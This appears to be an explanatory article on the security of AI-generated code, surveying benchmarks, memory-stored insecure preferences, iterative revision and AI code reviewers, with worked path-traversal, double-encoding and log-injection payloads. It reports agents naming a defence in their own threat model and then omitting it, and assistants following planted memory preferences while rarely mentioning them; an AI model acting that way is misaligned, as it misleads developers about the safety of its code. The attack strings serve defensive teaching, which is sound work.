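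GPT-5 wrote a working and secure program 51.4% of the time from a single request and 39.7% of the time from a conversation. Most of that drop came from programs that no longer worked. The share of all programs that worked but had a vulnerability rose only from 10.9% to 12.2%. Among working programs, however, the vulnerable share rose from 17% to 23%, which matters to anyone who tests only whether a program works. GPT-5 didn't solve the same tasks in both settings, so those last two percentages describe somewhat different sets of programs.

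These were short conversations about small programs. They show that splitting up a task can make a model worse at it, but they are weak evidence that splitting it up makes working code much less secure.

### Small applications and a large one

Theori used Xint, the security scanner it sells, to examine 28 applications. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 of them from scratch, each a link shortener or a simple message board. The other was Gnuboard7, a large content management system that an AI had rewritten from older software. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* counts 434 flaws after Theori removed duplicates and false alarms. Access-control flaws, which let users reach data or actions they shouldn't, made up 11% of the flaws in the small applications (22 of 196) and 28% in the large one (66 of 238).

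Theori hypothesizes that a check on whether a user owns a post is local and easy, while a rule that spans hundreds of endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests) will always be missing somewhere. Its data support this only modestly. The percentages are shares of all flaws, so they also depend on how common other flaws were. The small applications had many flaws that let an attacker overload the server, and without those the gap between the access-control shares narrows to 18% versus 31%. There was only one large application, a rewrite, and Theori had no human-written software for comparison. Its report also describes the flaws as proven exploitable in one place and "not exploit-proven" in another.

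The same data give some reason to doubt that models have mastered local fixes. Xint's headline finding that injection "barely showed up" holds for the small applications, where it accounted for 3 of 196 flaws, but in the large one it accounted for 41 of 238. Each of those 41 flaws may have had a simple fix, but a large program has many places that need one.

DryRun Security, which also sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, had Claude Code (using Sonnet 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.2) and Gemini (2.5 Pro) each build two applications one feature at a time. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 sets of changes contained at least one vulnerability. One application was a multiplayer racing game whose server handled both ordinary web requests and WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that the server and the browser can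 exchange messages at any time. All three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests, but none applied it to the WebSocket connections. They also wrote code to limit how often a user could send requests, but never connected it to the application. Someone who searched the code for these protections would have found them, even though they weren't applied where they were needed.

Both companies profit when AI-written code looks dangerous, and so does Tenzai, whose test of five coding agents appears in SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. Tenzai likewise found that the agents avoided SQL injection but did badly on security controls. The total flaw counts deserve some suspicion because they depend on what each company's scanner counts. The missing WebSocket check is more persuasive because it is a specific mistake that all three agents made.

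Enforcing a rule in a single place that every request must pass through is a partial remedy. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to build the same web application in FastAPI and in Next.js, then ran 33 attacks against each result. The FastAPI applications withstood 92% to 96% of the attacks, and the Next.js applications withstood 73% to 75%. About half of the difference came from protections that the agents couldn't omit because FastAPI supplies them automatically.

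### Revising the same program repeatedly

A model can also remove a precaution while it is changing something else. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and experts had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program over ten successive rounds, with no human changes in between. Depending on the series, the prompts asked for speed, new features, better security, or simply better code, and the process produced 400 programs in total.

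Shukla and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. That figure appears in the abstract, but they never show how they calculated it. It can't be an increase over the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities. In the detailed results, the average number of vulnerabilities per program did rise, from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

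The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with what the prompts asked for. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67, and requests for security to 38. In one series of vague requests, GPT-4o removed the prepared statements from a database program by the second round, and by the fourth it was joining strings to make commands.

This was a small experiment with one model, which is now old. It had no group of human programmers doing the same work, so it can't show that the model was the cause. New features mean more code, which usually has more flaws whoever writes it. The pattern isn't unique to GPT-4o, though. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that repeated revision made code worse, to varying extents, on three models, including GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3.

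Revision can also help when it focuses on security. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed and corrected their own code for three rounds, and the share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Most of the gain came in the first round.

Individual protections can disappear even when security improves on average. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and storage. A static analyser checked each file against a list of security rules, and the model then tried to fix the failures it reported, for up to five rounds. The share of checks that passed rose from 73% to 83%. But in 13.8% of the runs, at least one check that had passed in one round failed in the next.

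That figure is probably too high, because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If a file describes two storage areas and one of them fails the encryption check throughout, this method counts a regression. Agyekum and Santos therefore also used a stricter count, which includes a check only if it passed everywhere and then failed everywhere. That count gives 3.3%, but it misses files in which one storage area loses its encryption and the other keeps it. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

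A test or proof covers only the version of the program that was checked. If a model then revises the program, even to make it more secure, the old result doesn't apply to the new version without another check.

### Preferences stored in memory

Assistants such as ChatGPT can store a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. A request then reaches the model along with text that the user may have forgotten. In the formula $p(y \mid x)$, $x$ is everything the model receives, including stored preferences, earlier messages and existing code. Testing a request on its own therefore samples from a different distribution than the one that produces the user's output.

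In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of storing an unsafe preference, such as a weak encryption mode that a programmer chose to make debugging easier. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok 194 tasks in five languages. For each task, they told the assistant to remember a preference for the same flaw that the task risked, then asked for the code in separate sessions. The average vulnerability rate rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the language. In the Python tests, ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%.

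This was close to a worst case because each preference matched its task exactly. Outside an experiment, most stored preferences would be unrelated to the next request.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewording a request would avoid the effect. They chose Python requests (17 for ChatGPT and 14 for Gemini) for which the assistant had written safe code without the memory and vulnerable code with it. Another model reworded each request three times, and the assistant answered each version three times with the memory in place. All 93 rewordings led to vulnerable code at least once. For ChatGPT, 84% of answers to the original requests contained vulnerable code, compared with 75% to 82% of answers to the rewordings. For Gemini, the figures were 95% for the originals and 71% to 79% for the rewordings.

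Some of that fall is expected, because Chen and colleagues had picked the original requests for having produced vulnerable code. The test also didn't include the reworded requests with the memory off, and rewording alone can sometimes make code vulnerable. But the memory is a much more likely cause, because it would be surprising if all 93 rewordings had made the code vulnerable when the assistants had answered the originals safely.

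Adding a sentence that asked for secure code reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On requests where the memory had led to vulnerable code, ChatGPT's average vulnerability rate fell from 53% to 29% and Gemini's from 54% to 20%. Using a language model to screen preferences before the assistant stored them worked better, catching all 57 unsafe ones in the test. Screening removes unsafe preferences from $x$, but existing code and earlier messages can still affect what the model writes.

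### A filter that creates the attack

With nested data, the danger is that a program checks one layer and then acts on another. One example is the faulty repair for path traversal that deletes every `../` from a file name:

```python
name = name.replace("../", "")
```

This turns `../x` into `x`, as intended. But in `....//x`, Python finds a `../` starting at the third dot and deletes it, leaving `../x`. The original name was harmless on a Unix machine, where `....` is an ordinary folder name, so the filter created the attack.

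Running the filter twice stops this name, but an attacker can add another layer. Let $s_k$ be $2(k+1)$ dots followed by $k+1$ slashes, so that $s_0$ is `../`, $s_1$ is `....//` and $s_2$ is `......///`. Each pass deletes the last two dots and the first slash, which turns $s_k$ into $s_{k-1}$. After $k$ passes, $s_k$ is `../`, so some input gets through any fixed number of passes.

| Name in the archive | After one pass | After two passes | The repaired `unpack` function |
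|---|---|---|---|
| `../x` | `x` | `x` | refuses it |
| `....//x` | `../x` (escapes) | `x` | writes `x` in a folder called `....` |
| `......///x` | `....//x` | `../x` (escapes) | writes `x` in a folder called `......` |

A filter's result at one nesting depth does not predict its result at the next. The one-pass filter fails on `....//x` but happens to be safe on `......///x`, and the two-pass filter has the reverse results. If a model wrote the two-pass version, that code would pass a test suite containing only `../x` and `....//x`.

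A loop that deletes `../` until none is left would defeat every $s_k$, and it always finishes because each deletion shortens the name. Rejecting any name that contains `../` is simpler and also works at every depth. But neither method blocks an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` or an encoded `../`.

### Decoding twice

Web addresses can represent characters as percent codes. A dot is `%2e`, a slash is `%2f`, and the percent sign itself is `%25`. Because the percent sign has its own code, encodings can be nested. A slash becomes `%2f`, then `%252f`, then `%25252f`, with each further layer adding another `25`.

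This code checks a file name and then decodes it:

```python
name = request.args["file"]      # Flask has already decoded this once
if "../" in name:
    abort(400)
path = os.path.join(folder, unquote(name))
```

If an attacker requests `?file=%252e%252e%252fsecret.txt`, Flask decodes it once, so `name` is `%2e%2e%2fsecret.txt`. The check finds no `../` and lets it through. Then `unquote` decodes it again to `../secret.txt`, which leads out of the folder. A test with only one layer of encoding would miss this flaw, because Flask would decode the `../` before the check and the program would reject the request.

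A function might check a name correctly and pass it to another program that does the extra decoding. The function's safety then depends on the system around it, just as the search function's safety depended on the rest of the website.

### Why a fixed pattern is not enough

A more careful pattern can recognise some kinds of nesting. The regular expression `%(25)*2f`, for example, matches a slash with any number of layers of percent encoding. But no ordinary regular expression can match exactly the paths that stay inside a folder. Each folder name in a path goes down one level and each `..` goes up one, so `a/a/../../x` stays inside while `a/a/../../../x` leaves. Telling them apart requires keeping a count that can grow without limit, which an ordinary regular expression cannot do.

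A fixed pattern can't handle this because an ordinary regular expression is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, $m$. Repeating `a/` between 0 and $m$ times gives $m+1$ different inputs. The machine has only $m$ states, so two of these inputs, with $i$ and $j$ repetitions ($i < j$), must leave it in the same state. If we then add `../` repeated $j$ times, followed by `x`, to both, the machine must give the same answer for both paths. But the path with $j$ repetitions of `a/` stays inside the folder and the one with $i$ leaves it, so the answer is wrong for one of them.

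Real systems limit the length of a path, so an enormous pattern could in principle cover every case. It is more practical to reject every path that has `..` as a component. Like a sound analysis, this rule errs only on the safe side, by rejecting harmless paths such as `a/../x`. The counting argument also applies to nested brackets, and so to formats such as JSON and HTML, where elements can be nested to any depth.

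### Resolving the path before checking it

A parser works out the structure of its input instead of searching the text for suspicious patterns, and it can use a counter or a stack to follow nesting to any depth. `realpath` does this for file paths. It resolves every spelling of a location to the same result, so the repaired `unpack` function doesn't need a list of the ways an attacker might disguise a path.

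Checking a path works only if nothing decodes or changes the path afterward and the program uses the path it checked. Python's `tarfile` module broke the second condition when it created empty directories outside the destination folder.

Archives can also contain other archives. Suppose a program unpacks an archive with the repaired function, then unpacks any archives it finds among the files, each into a new, empty folder inside the current one. If an archive contains no others, the earlier argument shows that nothing is written outside its folder. If this holds for archives nested up to $k$ deep, it also holds for one nested $k+1$ deep, because its own files stay in its folder and the contents of each inner archive stay in a folder inside that one. By induction, the property holds at every depth, whereas tests with archives nested up to three deep would not check the fourth level.

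The induction works because the program applies the same check at every level. A language model provides no similar basis for induction, because a safe answer to a short request doesn't imply a safe answer when the same request comes with a long conversation or a large codebase.

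## Why known flaws persist in newer models and after correction

Path traversal, SQL injection and the fixes for both are older than language models. Warnings and corrected code have been public for years, so models have probably trained on them, yet models still write code with these flaws.

In the 2021 study *Asleep at the Keyboard*, which supplied Vallez and colleagues with their tasks, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 scenarios built around the flaws that MITRE ranked as most dangerous. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). The same paper cites a later count of Copilot snippets in public GitHub projects, where 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets had a weakness. The lower rates are unsurprising, since nobody had picked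 those programs to invite a flaw.

### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has tested more than 100 models since 2025, using a method described in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model fills the gap, and the request never mentions security. The tasks cover four languages and four classes of flaw (SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection), with five functions for each combination. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result only for the class of flaw that the task is meant to test.

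Veracode (2026) announced in October that 18 recent models had written secure code for 62% of the tasks on average, up from 56% in July and 55% in the first report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, at 73%. Veracode attributes most of the gain to cross-site scripting, where the pass rate rose to 18%. Pass rates stayed at 13% for log injection, 87% for encryption and 84% for SQL injection.

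Veracode calls 73% a record, but its July report lists GPT-5 Mini at 72% in 2025, and each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points. Only Qwen 3.7-Max appears in both the July and October rankings, so the two averages cover almost entirely different models. The announcement praises "near-perfect functionality", but the test measured only whether the code was valid enough to compile, not whether it did its job.

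The pass rates for the four classes can't come from the same 18 models as the 62% overall rate. Each class has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the four rates should average 62%, but they average about 50%. The class rates probably cover every model since the series began. If the 18 recent models scored about 87% on encryption and 84% on SQL injection, they must have averaged nearly 40% on the other two classes, so their pass rate on cross-site scripting is probably higher than 18%.

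Log injection is easy to show in one line of Python:

```python
log.warning("failed login for %s", username)
```

An attacker can submit a username that contains a line break followed by `password changed for admin`. The log then has an extra line that looks genuine, which could mislead whoever investigates the attack. Replacing `%s` with `%r` makes Python print the line break as the two characters `\n`, so the entry stays on one line.

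Veracode argues that models do badly here because the flaw depends on where the data came from. A prepared statement is the right choice for any database query, so a model can learn to always use one. But a model can't determine from one function whether `username` came from an untrusted user or from another part of the program. It would have to follow the data across several functions.

That explanation is incomplete, because a programmer who doesn't know where `username` came from can still write `%r`. Tracing the data is necessary only for deciding when to skip that precaution. Another possible explanation is that most published code logs values as they are, and models imitate it. Veracode has also changed its account of cross-site scripting. In July it described both this flaw and log injection as an "architectural limitation" that more training data would not solve. In October, after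 the pass rate had risen, it called cross-site scripting the easiest of the flaws to fix through pattern recognition.

### Kabanov's rerun of SusVibes

Veracode tested models without tools, asking them to fill in one function. Ilya Kabanov, who runs a research organisation called The Weather Report, tested coding agents on whole features. He used 200 tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark of features that human developers first wrote with a vulnerability. He tested two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each in its maker's own agent software. Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's page on the study, *Capability Without Security*, The Weather Report kept full control over the choice of benchmarks and models, the design, the analysis and the conclusions.

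The agents produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 44% to 61% for the previous generation. Only 24% to 36% of the solutions were both working and secure. (Checkmarx's page presents that range as a share of the working code instead of all the tasks, but the difference is small because nearly all the code worked.) Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports that 65% to 75% of the working solutions contained the vulnerability that a human had already found and fixed.

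One of these was a path traversal in Starlette, a Python web framework, which its maintainers fixed in 2023. The original code relied on `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares paths one character at a time. DeepSeek-Coder used the same function in its "secure" archive program. In 2026 an agent rebuilt the Starlette feature and reintroduced the path traversal.

Kabanov then tried several remedies, each more expensive than the last.

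| What he added | Working and secure | Cost, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24–36% | 1× |
| A one-line reminder to follow security best practices | 1 to 8 points more | not given |
| Maximum reasoning effort | no gain in a spot check, and half as many working solutions | not given |
| Threat modelling before the code | 43–49% | about 2× |
| Threat modelling, then a security review of the code | 47–56% | about 2.5× |

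Threat modelling means listing who might attack a program, and how, before designing it. It brought by far the largest gain, and the later review added a little more. Even with both, almost half or more of the tasks ended without a secure, working solution. The costs in the table are Checkmarx's. Express Computer and Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, put the computing cost of the full procedure at four to five times that of writing the code alone. About half of the security issues flagged during the study were false alarms, so some of that money was spent on flaws that did not exist.

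In several of the failures Kabanov examined, the agent named the exact defence in its own threat model, then wrote the code without it.

Checkmarx concludes that AI-written code is "getting unsafer", because the gap between working code and secure code widened from 38 to 63 percentage points across one generation of Claude models. The gap is a common measure, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses it to follow families of models over time. But it can mislead. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a working solution and $S$ the share with one that is also secure, the gap is $F - S$, while the chance that a working solution is vulnerable is

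$$\frac{F - S}{F}.$$

When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet in Claude Code, $F$ was 41.4% and $S$ was 5.9%, so the gap was about 36 points and 86% of the working solutions were vulnerable. With the newer Claude model, the gap was 63 points and $F$ was between 83% and 95%, so between 66% and 76% of working solutions were vulnerable. The comparison is rough because the models and the sets of tasks differ somewhat, but it suggests that a working program from the newer model is less likely to be vulnerable. However, the number of vulnerable programs that work well enough to be used has grown.

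Checkmarx also acknowledges that the rate in everyday code is probably lower than on SusVibes.

A separate study, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), found very similar results with newer models. Agents attempted 150 scenarios at three scales, from a single function to a whole repository. Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions out of 450, and 113 of them were secure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 401, and 111 were secure. About 72% of each model's working solutions were therefore vulnerable, even at the highest effort setting.

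### Where the flaws come from

The most common explanation is the training data. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a Veracode executive points out that public code mixes secure and insecure examples, including WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application used to teach security. A model learns to treat all of it as an acceptable way to answer a request.

Some flaws look copied from training data. Theori's scan of 28 AI-built applications found that exposed secrets, such as passwords or signing keys written into the code, made up nearly half of the critical flaws. Help Net Security notes that default keys like these appear in quick-start templates, which are common in the training data. Kordonsky and colleagues found that the same flaws keep turning up with the same features, which also fits a model that reuses a few templates.

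But mixed examples can't fully explain why the flaw persists, because public code is also full of SQL injection, which models now avoid most of the time. Perhaps models do better with SQL because tutorials constantly recommend the standard safe way to write a query, while hardly anyone recommends `%r` for log entries. Testing this properly would require training two otherwise identical models on different code, and observing finished models is no substitute.

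Another explanation concerns the later stages of training, when developers reward a model for code that passes tests. Suppose a model can write a safe or an unsafe version of a program, and it writes the safe one with probability $q$. The safe version passes the functional tests with probability $a$ and the unsafe one with probability $b$. If each pass earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

$$qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b).$$

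If the two versions pass equally often, then $a = b$ and the average reward doesn't depend on $q$, so training doesn't favour the safe version. If the safe version fails slightly more often, perhaps because its path check sometimes rejects a legitimate file name, $a$ is smaller than $b$ and training favours the unsafe version. Adding a test for the flaw means only the safe version can earn the reward. The average reward is then $qa$, which rises with $q$, so training favours the safe version.

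This would explain why working code has become much more common while most of it remains vulnerable. It would also explain the default keys, because an application with a default key passes every functional test. The evidence is indirect, since AI companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check it.

Another reason is that requests for code often don't mention security. Veracode deliberately leaves it out of its prompts, reasoning that programmers usually concentrate on what the code should do. People may not notice the omission. In a study by Perry and colleagues, summarised in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. The effect on security isn't always large. *Decalage* (2026) cites another study, of 58 students writing C, in which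 an assistant raised the rate of critical bugs by no more than 10%.

In Kabanov's test, though, a reminder added at most 8 points, which suggests that silence about security is not the main cause. Missing information about the project may matter more. On the 52 scenarios in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that all six models could get working at every scale, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code for 12 at function scale and 22 at repository scale, possibly because a repository shows how the rest of the project handles the same danger. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested in the same way, did no better at repository scale.

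None of these causes fully explains why some agents named a defence and then left it out, a pattern that others besides Kabanov have seen. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models with a better grasp of secure-coding principles wrote more secure code, but that models often recognised the relevant principle and still failed to apply it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reviewed agents' working notes and also found cases where the agent acknowledged a risk and then introduced it.

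An agent can write "check that the path stays inside the folder" in its notes and still produce a program without that check. The note becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes the check more likely. But the model still samples the program one token at a time, and nothing in that process compares the finished program with the notes. The study of vibe-coded applications concludes that an agent has to be made to enforce a security requirement before it can call the task complete. In practice, other software has to look for the check.

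### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to add a one-sentence reminder to the prompt, but this has never helped much. *Decalage* describes an early study by Khoury and colleagues in which ChatGPT often wrote insecure C and C++ programs at first, and follow-up prompts helped only marginally. Kabanov's reminder also made little difference with models several generations newer.

A vague instruction can reduce one kind of flaw while increasing another. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that when the prompt asked for "production-ready" code, failures in the category "hidden security rules" fell from 24.2% of runs to 6.1%, but failures in the category "insecure instructions" rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Measuring only the first category would have missed that increase.

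More detailed instructions work better. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, had more than 30 models build over 15,000 applications and compared the results with and without curated security rules. Vague instructions again did little, while the rules cut measured risk by up to 70%. The average reduction was 54% for the less risky half of the models and 34% for the riskier half.

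Secure Code Warrior's rankings also disagree with Veracode's. In tests without any rules, Secure Code Warrior gave Claude Opus 5.5 a mean risk score of 43.6 and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna 19.4 (lower is better). In Veracode's test, Opus 5.5 was ahead, 73% to 66%. Secure Code Warrior scored whole applications and Veracode scored single functions, so both results may be accurate, but neither supports a general claim that one model is safer.

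A list of rules covers only the flaws its author thought of, and general rules don't cover what is particular to one application. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared a general web security standard with requirements written for the application being built. Those requirements define the users, the things they may act on, the operations, and what should happen when the program refuses a request. For the website of private notes, a general standard might include the rule "enforce access control". A specific requirement would be that every operation, including reading and searching, must behave as though a note doesn't exist if the user doesn't own it.

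The specific requirements helped more, and the study recommends preparing them before anyone generates code. A model can draft them, but the study found that experts still had to refine the draft. The search function failed because the rule was missing from the request, and this remedy addresses that cause. It also takes the most human effort, because someone has to know the rule.

It is uncertain how well any of these gains would hold if the instruction were reworded. If an instruction is barely enough to make the model write safe code, a different wording may lead it to write unsafe code again, and an average over many tasks would not show this.

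### Returning an analyser's report to the model

Another remedy is to revise the program rather than the request. The model writes a draft, a static analyser checks it, and the software sends any warnings back to the model with an instruction to fix them. This repeats until the analyser gives no more warnings or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

What this can achieve depends mostly on what the analyser misses. Let $v$ be the share of first drafts with a flaw, $d$ the share of flaws that the analyser detects, and $r$ the chance that the model repairs a reported flaw in one round. If the analyser misses the same flaws every time and the repairs introduce no new ones, the share of programs that are still vulnerable after $k$ rounds is

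$$v(1-d) + vd(1-r)^k.$$

Suppose that 40% of programs start with a flaw, the analyser detects 80% of flaws, and the model repairs 70% of the reported flaws in each round. After one round, 17.6% of the programs are still vulnerable. After five rounds, about 8% are, and further rounds don't help because the analyser never reports the remaining flaws.

If the experimenters then measure success with the same analyser, they will see the vulnerable share fall from 32% to almost zero, when it actually fell from 40% to 8%. The real improvement is large, but reporting that no warnings remain would badly overstate it. Measuring it accurately requires a different final check, such as an attack written for each task.

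Feedback has an advantage over prompting because the analyser applies the same rules to the finished program however the request was worded. If it has a rule for a flaw, it will report that flaw even when only an odd phrasing produces it. It misses flaws it has no rule for. An analyser that checks for SQL injection will pass the search function in the notes example, which breaks only the ownership rule.

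Repairs can also do damage. Agyekum and Santos found that some protections disappeared between rounds. False alarms add to this risk because they prompt the model to change correct code. So the functional tests and the checks for flaws already fixed have to run again after every round.

### Training for secure code

Prompts and feedback have to be applied to every program, but training changes the model itself, so that it writes safer code even for a user who never mentions security.

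The older way to do this is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a model on chosen examples of secure code. This makes the tokens in those examples more probable, and developers hope the model also learns the general habit of writing secure code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, tests score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes a test for the flaw, as in the calculation above, training favors the safe version.

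*SecureVibe* (2026) trains models with examples and hints from two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7, and some versions add reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the trained models on two outside benchmarks, SusVibes and BaxBench. BaxBench asks for complete server programs, and in earlier tests attackers could exploit roughly half of the programs that worked. Every trained version improved on both benchmarks. A version with reinforcement learning gained the most on BaxBench, while a different version did best on SusVibes.

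The training did not seem to make the models worse at writing working code, since they kept their general ability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects. This matters because a model can easily become safer by writing less code.

The improvement on outside benchmarks is the best sign so far that secure training teaches something more general than memorised repairs. It doesn't show whether a model will avoid classes of flaw that weren't in its training, because the outside benchmarks may well contain the same classes as the training tasks. To test that, researchers would have to leave a whole class, such as log injection, out of the training and see whether the model still avoids it. They would need a separate test for rewording, with many phrasings of each task.

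*SecureVibe* also reports a smaller gap between working and secure code on SusVibes than GPT-5.6 Sol has. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can have a smaller gap just by solving fewer tasks. A model that completes only 40% of the tasks can't have a gap of more than 40 points.

If a model is trained with rewards based on an analyser's results, a program whose flaw the analyser misses gets the same reward as a safe one, and training will make both more likely. Tests that attack the program are harder for a flawed program to pass by accident, but they cover only the attacks that someone wrote.

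Training can make a model very unlikely to call an unsafe function, but the function remains available and the model can still call it. Some software projects avoid the problem by removing the function.

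## What an AI reviewer's clean report shows

No prompt or training method so far makes a generator write safe code every time, so many developers also have an AI reviewer read the code before they release it. A reviewer that reports a path traversal flaw is claiming that at least one archive can make the program write a file outside the intended folder. A clean report could therefore mean, at most, that no archive can do this.

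An archive with an entry called `../../etc/passwd` is enough to prove that the original `unpack` function has a flaw, even if an unreliable model suggested the archive. No single archive can prove that a function has no flaw, so a developer who accepts a clean report is relying on the reviewer not to have missed anything.

How much a clean report should reassure that developer depends on what else the reviewer passes. Let $v$ be the share of programs that are vulnerable before the review, $m$ the share of vulnerable programs that the reviewer passes, and $s$ the share of safe programs that it passes. Among the programs with a clean report, the share that is still vulnerable is

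$$\frac{vm}{vm + (1-v)s}.$$

Suppose 40% of programs are vulnerable, and the reviewer gives a clean report to 20% of the vulnerable ones and 90% of the safe ones. About 13% of the programs with a clean report would be vulnerable. If the reviewer gave clean reports to vulnerable and safe programs at the same rate, that share would stay at 40%, and a clean report would be no evidence of safety.

Researchers can measure $m$ in an experiment because they know which programs have flaws. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software, so even when a reviewer finds thousands of them, the share it missed remains unknown.

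### What the strongest reviewers have found

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, to look for flaws in important software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

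Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, which included reproducing the problem and rating its severity again. They concluded that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

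Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, accepts that the project is finding many vulnerabilities but distrusts the figures. He objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic won't release the details, and he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had already said in its own update that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, that some patches appear without a public notice, and that maintainers are overloaded. Those reasons are plausible, and the outside firms' checks are some evidence for the figures, but nobody else can verify the totals until Anthropic publishes the details.

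OpenAI's reviewing agent, Codex Security, scanned more than 1.2 million commits (sets of changes to code) in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI says it reported critical vulnerabilities to projects including OpenSSH, GnuTLS, PHP and Chromium, and that the reports led to fourteen CVE numbers. The CVE numbers are better evidence of real vulnerabilities than the totals, which count everything the tool reported.

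These reviewers clearly find serious flaws in software that experts have studied for years, and their results give some idea of how much an earlier review can miss. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and some of the flaws may have been new. But most of them are unlikely to have appeared within two versions, so the earlier search probably missed many, and how many the later search missed is unknown.

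### Reviewing the same code again

An AI reviewer samples its answer, so a second review of the same code can produce a different report. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of Claude Code, with Sonnet 4, and Codex, with o4-mini, on 11 large open-source web applications. Each tool looked for one class of flaw at a time, and Semgrep's staff checked every finding by hand. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Anthropic's 90.6% suggests that reviewers have improved a great deal since then, but it covers only findings the model itself had rated as serious.

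Semgrep repeated the same search on three of the applications, looking for code that gives users access to records without checking who owns them, like the search function in the private notes website. The three runs on one application gave 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped.

Semgrep says it could not measure how many flaws the agents missed, but its figures imply a minimum for that application. In the main experiment, Claude Code reported ten ownership flaws there, and all ten were real. If the ten were separate, the run with three findings missed at least seven.

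Semgrep attributes the variation mainly to the size of the codebases. An agent that reads a large project has to summarise what it has seen, and the summary can omit a function's name or where a permission check happens. Results still vary with more recent models. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports differences of up to 30% between identical runs, in both the number of findings and their severity ratings.

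Tenable also found that only a fraction of the reported flaws were "true exposures". That doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because Tenable applied a stricter standard. It checked whether an attacker could reach each one and whether another protection already blocked the attack.

Snyk (2026) ran the most detailed test of repeatability, with 300 scans of ten small JavaScript applications. Fifty used Snyk's own static analyser, and the other 250 used Claude models in five configurations, with five identical runs of each configuration per application. Snyk compared the models' findings with a list of 44 flaws that its analyser reports.

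Of the models' 158 findings that were on the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Their other 161 findings were much less stable. Only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one. The table shows that most of those 80 came from three configurations.

| Claude model and effort setting | Share of Snyk's list found | Findings not on the list | Of those, seen in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
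| Opus 4.6, medium | 68% | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 68% | 6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 71% | 36 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81% | 60 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 81% | 54 | 25 |

Snyk's scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. A model got credit for a listed flaw if it named the right class, even in the wrong place. For unlisted findings, Snyk also compared the file and line number, so the same issue reported on a neighbouring line could count as new.

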